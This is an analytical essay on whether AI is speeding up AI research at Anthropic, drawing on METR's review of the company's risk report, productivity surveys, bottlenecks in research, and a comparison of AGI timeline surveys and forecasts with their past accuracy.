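Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they should have to. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that its staff disagree about how to interpret the evidence. But most of those who worked on the project came to believe in a large acceleration that would have surprised them beforehand. Their change of mind is evidence, although outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning behind it.

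In August, Anthropic claimed a smaller speed-up from AI in public than it considered plausible in private, which is evidence against the suspicion that it exaggerates the speed-up to impress investors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's risk report. The public version said AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. From one of the private indicators, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

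### What the companies count

Anthropic's broadest measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries the work forward under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work and put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

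Many different curves fit two points, though. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points, like those METR uses for time horizons, reaches 92% as early as February 2027. Neither accounts for the possibility that companies hand over the easiest work first. Claude leading a larger share of research also doesn't necessarily speed up development. If Claude leads a quarter of the projects but people still have to finish the rest before training can start, the next model arrives no sooner.

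The largest estimates of AI's effect on productivity come from staff surveys. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, gentic.news reports. By October, employees answering informal Slack polls estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Another reason to discount such answers is that developers in METR's 2025 experiment believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

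Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that even though coding is only part of research, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line is as good and as concise as a line written before 2025. If agents write two lines where a person would have written one, eight times as much code represents only four times as much work. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

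Anthropic has also tested whether models could replace its researchers. On one test in the August risk report, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so Model 2's higher score is modest evidence of a trend. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had lost some confidence in its assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

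OpenAI counts the real research tasks that agents complete on their own. By that measure, agents got much better at long tasks between March and October, though Ramez Naam found only slow growth in their 80% horizon. Both results are compatible with METR's finding. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant can save a lot of time without being reliable enough to work alone. But Naam's reading counts against the view that AI will soon do research without people. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI is aiming for a model that can do AI research by March 2028.

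### Which steps still depend on people and chips

To improve a model, a researcher thinks of a change, such as a new way to reward good answers. Someone then codes it, tests it on a small model, studies the results and decides whether to drop it, adjust it or include it in the next big training run. Of these steps, AI agents are fastest at the coding. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a benchmark in which a system reruns a published paper's code on its data to confirm the results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

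As with software releases, speeding up only some of the steps has a limited effect on the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose the steps that AI now makes 12 times as fast used to take 55% of the total time, and nothing else has changed. The total falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, so the pace doubles. Employees could therefore be right about a twelvefold gain on much of their own work while the company as a whole moves only twice as fast. Even if AI did those steps instantly, the pace would be only 2.2 times the original. For research to go much faster than that, AI has to speed up the other steps.

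People at Anthropic now have more code to review than they can easily handle. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this as the company's new bottleneck. Better models may remove this bottleneck by reviewing the code themselves, if the company trusts them to do it.

Experiments are harder to speed up, because a training run that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them even if an agent writes the code in an hour. More ideas can mean a longer queue for the chips. Agents can save some computing by catching mistakes before a run starts, stopping hopeless runs early and trying ideas on smaller models first. Better algorithms also get more out of each chip. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and a company can find out which ones fail only by paying for a large run.

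METR looked for limits on algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of any that would stop further progress within twelve months. It isn't confident in that conclusion because its understanding of these limits changed several times during the project. Anthropic redacted the details. The finding also covers only a year, whereas 80,000 Hours expects a shortage of chips and power around 2030.

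The evidence is most mixed on research judgement. Anthropic compared models with people at choosing the next step in a research session. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, gentic.news reports. People were still better at deciding which problems matter and recognising dead ends. Models are hard to train for these decisions because the reward comes late. A researcher may need months to learn that a promising project was a mistake, whereas a program can test code in seconds.

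In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and Anthropic's internal models are newer. Still, the results match METR's October finding that AI at Anthropic could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers there spoke of "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

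### Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

Each improvement in AI speeds up the research needed for the next one, but it also uses up the easiest ideas, so the next one takes more research to find. Suppose that AGI is ten improvements away and that the first takes a year. If each improvement makes research 20% faster and the next one needs 10% more research, each takes about 8% less time than the one before, and all ten take about seven years. If the next one needs 30% more research, each takes about 8% longer, and all ten take almost fifteen years. AI speeds up research equally in both cases, so we can't tell which one we are in just from evidence that it is helping.

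Recursive self-improvement produces runaway acceleration only if gains in research speed continue to outpace the growing difficulty of the problems. The record so far gives some reason to doubt that they will. The steady rise of Epoch's index depended on exponential growth in computing power and spending, as it would if each gain took more effort than the last. But AI did little of the research until recently, so the record shows how fast problems get harder but very little about how much capable AI researchers could offset that. METR did not observe strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic and sees a significant risk of further acceleration, but warns that it may be missing important limits.

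Anthropic has described three possible futures, summarised by The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls because the growth curves flatten or because energy and chips run short. In the second, AI keeps making research more efficient while people choose its direction, so a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks it is on the second path.

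thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That requires AI to take over the judgement, checking and planning that people still do, as well as to write code faster. METR's other November publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), took a middle position on the models of mid-July. It agreed with Anthropic that their catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

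The next year should help show whether the pace of progress doubled once or keeps rising. Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before the acceleration. If the pace stays at double that rate, the index would gain about 30 points between October 2026 and October 2027. If the pace starts at 30 points a year and doubles over that period, the index would gain about 43. To detect the difference, researchers will need access to unreleased models and harder benchmarks, including some that test untidy work.

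## Surveys, forecasts and their record

Five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, announced that they expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. Most surveys give much later dates for AGI, some after 2040. Part of the gap comes from real disagreement, and part comes from asking different people about different events at different times.

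### The main forecasts side by side

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. Katja Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led all four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team asks people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals when "high-level machine intelligence" will have a 50% chance of existing. The term means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The team collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that about 10% of the 19,874 invitations received a reply and that 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

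The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

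Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, has two well-known questions about AGI. The first, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system to pass a conversation test, a set of Winograd sentences and a mathematics exam, and to learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stricter question adds programming, exams in many subjects and assembling a model car from instructions.

Two other surveys asked about methods. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published answers from 475 people, mostly academics. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026.

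| Who answered | When | Event | Median or result | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts, same survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 | Same |
| AAAI panel, 475 people | Published March 2025 | Scaling current approaches yields AGI | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely | No date asked |
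| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Published June 2026 | Same | 2047 | Same |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None |
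| Cybernews, 103 researchers | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on many intellectual tasks, including untrained ones | In three to five years | None |
| AI Futures Project, its own forecasters | November 2026 | AI can replace a company's AI researchers | 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |

### Why the dates differ so much

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. Every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under human supervision, says that automating all labour also requires economic deployment. But the survey asked when automation would be feasible, not when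 employers would adopt it. Grace's team says the reason for the gap is unclear. One guess is that respondents took "task" to mean a well-defined assignment but thought of an occupation as also including less defined work, such as noticing that a client wants something different from what he asked for.

News reports usually quote only the date for tasks, which was 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both of the survey's questions, fits curves to them more flexibly, and gets a median of 2073. Grace's team also words the question in two ways, asking some people for the year in which the chance will reach 50% and others for the chance by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing effects of this kind can move the median by ten to fifteen years for the same event.

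The Forecasting Research Institute's question assumes the event happens before 2100, so its median dates are earlier than unconditional ones would be. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the event happens by then. Someone who agrees, and whose median date is 2050 if it does happen, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). That person's unconditional median is later than 2050, in the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8).

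The timing of the surveys explains less of the difference between their forecasts than one might expect. AI Impacts ran its latest survey before agents became useful to most programmers, so its forecast of 2042 is probably out of date. The forecasts from its earlier surveys, which used nearly identical questions, were 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts answered in the spring of 2026 and still gave a later date than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Under the Institute's question, AI must meet a demanding standard in every desk job, and a panel must agree that it has.

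Survey results also depend on who answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier labs. The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few lab staff, because their companies publish less than they used to. Lab staff know more about unreleased models but, like their employers, stand to gain from forecasts that AGI will arrive early.

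The Cybernews poll is the newest and has the smallest sample. Of the researchers polled, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Together they make up 66%, yet 52.4% of all the researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. These two shares add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% of the researchers hold both views, which makes the AAAI panel's 76% weak evidence for a late date.

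### How the AI Futures Project gets a date

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and then becomes superintelligent. The group's forecasts now come from a computer model with three milestones:

- **Automated coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
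- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

The forecasters first estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The model then simulates how automation speeds up research, which increases effective compute. Once coding is automated, the main missing ability is "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Each forecaster supplies a range of plausible values for the unknown quantities, from which the simulations produce a range of dates.

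At first the group estimated the requirement for an automated coder from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon is long enough. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate it. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, their favourite, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They also describe a simpler calculation that gives similar dates:

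T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

T is the number of months until an automated coder exists, u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and d is the number of months the gain, u − 1, takes to double. The 1 is subtracted because an uplift of 1 means no gain. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

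Changing the first and last of these estimates has a large effect:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles in 3.5 months | 5 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | May 2028 | February 2029 | August 2031 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | early 2030 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | November 2028 |

Nobody has measured either quantity well. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join an experiment that might make them work without it. Kokotajlo chose 2 after weighing these and other estimates.

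Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that all three ways of estimating the requirement gave similar dates. Still, the three forecasters' medians for an automated coder differed: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland). Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070, so his median alone does not show how uncertain he was.

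### From 2028 to 2029 and back to 2027

*Introducing AI 2027* reported in April 2025 that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year. His co-authors had later medians, and one suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

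*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, progress that takes twelve months in the scenario would take more than eighteen. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July, and their group put it at 70–90% in August.

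Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 at the end of 2025 to mid-2028 by April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two main reasons. METR's time horizons were doubling faster than the forecasters had thought, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one.

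The largest revision came on 10 November, in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used the assessment to estimate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. All of the forecasters now expected a SAR in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Lifland had not expected even an automated coder, the easier milestone, until 2030.

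They reached 2027 by several methods. They estimated that a SAR would arrive in July or September 2027 if progress continued at its recent pace with no further help from automation. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, while extrapolating staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. They also reran the full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI's effect matched the 1.7, which gave the earliest median, February 2027.

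The February date is the weakest of these. In the typical simulated future they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The other routes don't depend on that assumption, but most of them rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

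### How far the milestones are from AGI

A SAR doesn't have to be AGI, because it could design better models and still be unable to run a café or understand a customer's mood. Minimal AGI doesn't have to be a SAR either, because most people couldn't do frontier AI research.

TED-AI is far more demanding than most definitions of AGI. It would meet Legg's definition, and OpenAI's if desk work makes up most valuable work. It should also meet Hassabis's, unless "virtually all tasks" leaves out something that people can do. It would not have to do physical work, such as greasing a car. Minimal AGI could come well before TED-AI, so anyone who gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 should give minimal AGI at least the same chance.

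### Objections to the November forecast

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's report in an earlier post but became less comfortable with that position within three weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the report does not address the step from a SAR to TED-AI. People who expect AGI late usually think this step needs data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect, so evidence that AI speeds up AI research gives them no reason to change their minds. This is a serious objection to the 35–65% estimate for TED-AI, but it doesn't apply to the prediction of a SAR in 2027.

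Naam also attributes less of the acceleration to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done would want to give them more chips. According to a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 even if AI helped no more than before. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to greater spending and other inputs.

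Tadepalli then tests the high uplift figures by asking what people would give up to keep their AI. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working about 1.3 times as fast. The comparison isn't exact, since GPT-5.2 is already a useful assistant, but asking the question this way is better than asking for a multiple because people have to think about what they would lose.

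These objections affect the forecast for a SAR less than they seem to. Even if much of the acceleration came from adding chips for experiments, progress stays fast for as long as the company can keep adding them. The route that assumes no further help from automation would then still point to 2027. That route would fail if the recent pace proved temporary, or if progress on Anthropic's tests overstated progress in research taste.

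Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small circle. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Paul Christiano, who warned of a possible disaster within six months, are married. Warnings from people who read the same report and talk to one another are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements. Even in this circle, most people expect the most extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

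### The record of the optimists

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Like Minsky's 1970 forecast, this was wrong by decades. Simon had also predicted in 1958, with Allen Newell, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took almost forty, so a missed date doesn't show that the goal was impossible.

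Driverless cars are a more recent case. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo opened its service to the public three years after his deadline, in only part of one metropolitan area. Elon Musk promised in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Both men had seen prototypes that drove well most of the time, and they underestimated how long it would take to make the cars handle rare situations. Forecasters could make the same mistake about AI agents that can complete most of an office task.

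In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions, made from 1950 onward, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts disagreed widely with one another, and as a group their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters always expect AI just in time to save their own lives, and found no good evidence for it.

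However, the list of failed forecasts is long partly because, until AGI arrives, a forecast can only be proved wrong by being too early. Simon's forecast failed in 1985, but a 1965 forecast that AGI would take two hundred years can't be proved wrong before 2165 unless AGI arrives first. The AI Impacts surveys also differ from the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found. If researchers had always said "twenty years", their median date would have moved later with each survey, but it moved nineteen years earlier between 2016 and 2024.

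### The record of the sceptics

Forecasters who revise in the same direction every time were probably too cautious at first. The clearest evidence comes from questions whose outcomes are now known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%. Models from two companies reached that level in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark scores suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

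The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 made a similar mistake. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for top journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. This may not count as AI's own solution because Alpöge took part in the work, but an error of about 24 years is too large to blame on wording. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*.

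Cotra's 2020 forecast shows where one such error came from. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system and when someone would pay for it, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they improved by 200%. Over five years, her assumed rate compounds to a factor of 3.7 and the actual rate to a factor of 243. She had relied mainly on a single paper about one old image-recognition task.

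Opinions about AI also fluctuate more than its rate of progress. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade, but two months later compared the new ones to a powerful alien tool. Many forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, while Epoch's index rose at a nearly constant rate.

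### What a good record on benchmarks is worth

Optimists have therefore done better than sceptics on recent benchmarks, though *AI 2027* shows that they can overshoot too. Sarma and colleagues note that no AGI forecasts have resolved yet, so nobody's accuracy on them can be checked. A good record on other questions makes a forecaster more credible on AGI only if the same skill or theory applies there.

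Suppose someone considers three views of AI progress. The first, which they give a 40% chance, is that progress is about to stall. The second, at 30%, is that it continues on tasks with checkable answers but leaves some ordinary human abilities out of reach for decades. The third, also at 30%, is that it soon covers everything. Models then saturate a hard benchmark, which had a 10% chance of happening under the first view and a 90% chance under each of the others.

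| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 40% | 7% |
| Progress continues only on checkable tasks | 30% | 47% |
| Progress soon covers everything | 30% | 47% |

The evidence has nearly ruled out a stall, which makes AGI soon considerably more likely. But it has not changed the relative likelihood of the second and third views, and a hundred more saturated benchmarks of the same kind would not change it either. Sceptics who predicted a stall have lost credibility, but not those who accepted rapid progress in mathematics and coding and doubted that it would extend to learning on the job.

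The record of *AI 2027* depends on what is measured. An August self-assessment found that reality had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which is good for a forecast that most readers found extreme. But Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. *AI 2027* had projected horizons on METR-style tasks and warned that real work might lag behind them, so the error mainly shows how little the benchmark forecast implied about real work, rather than that a prediction failed. Forecasters could build a more relevant record by predicting how many mistakes an agent will make in its sixth month in the same office, or when Epoch's staff will first accept an agent's work as good enough.
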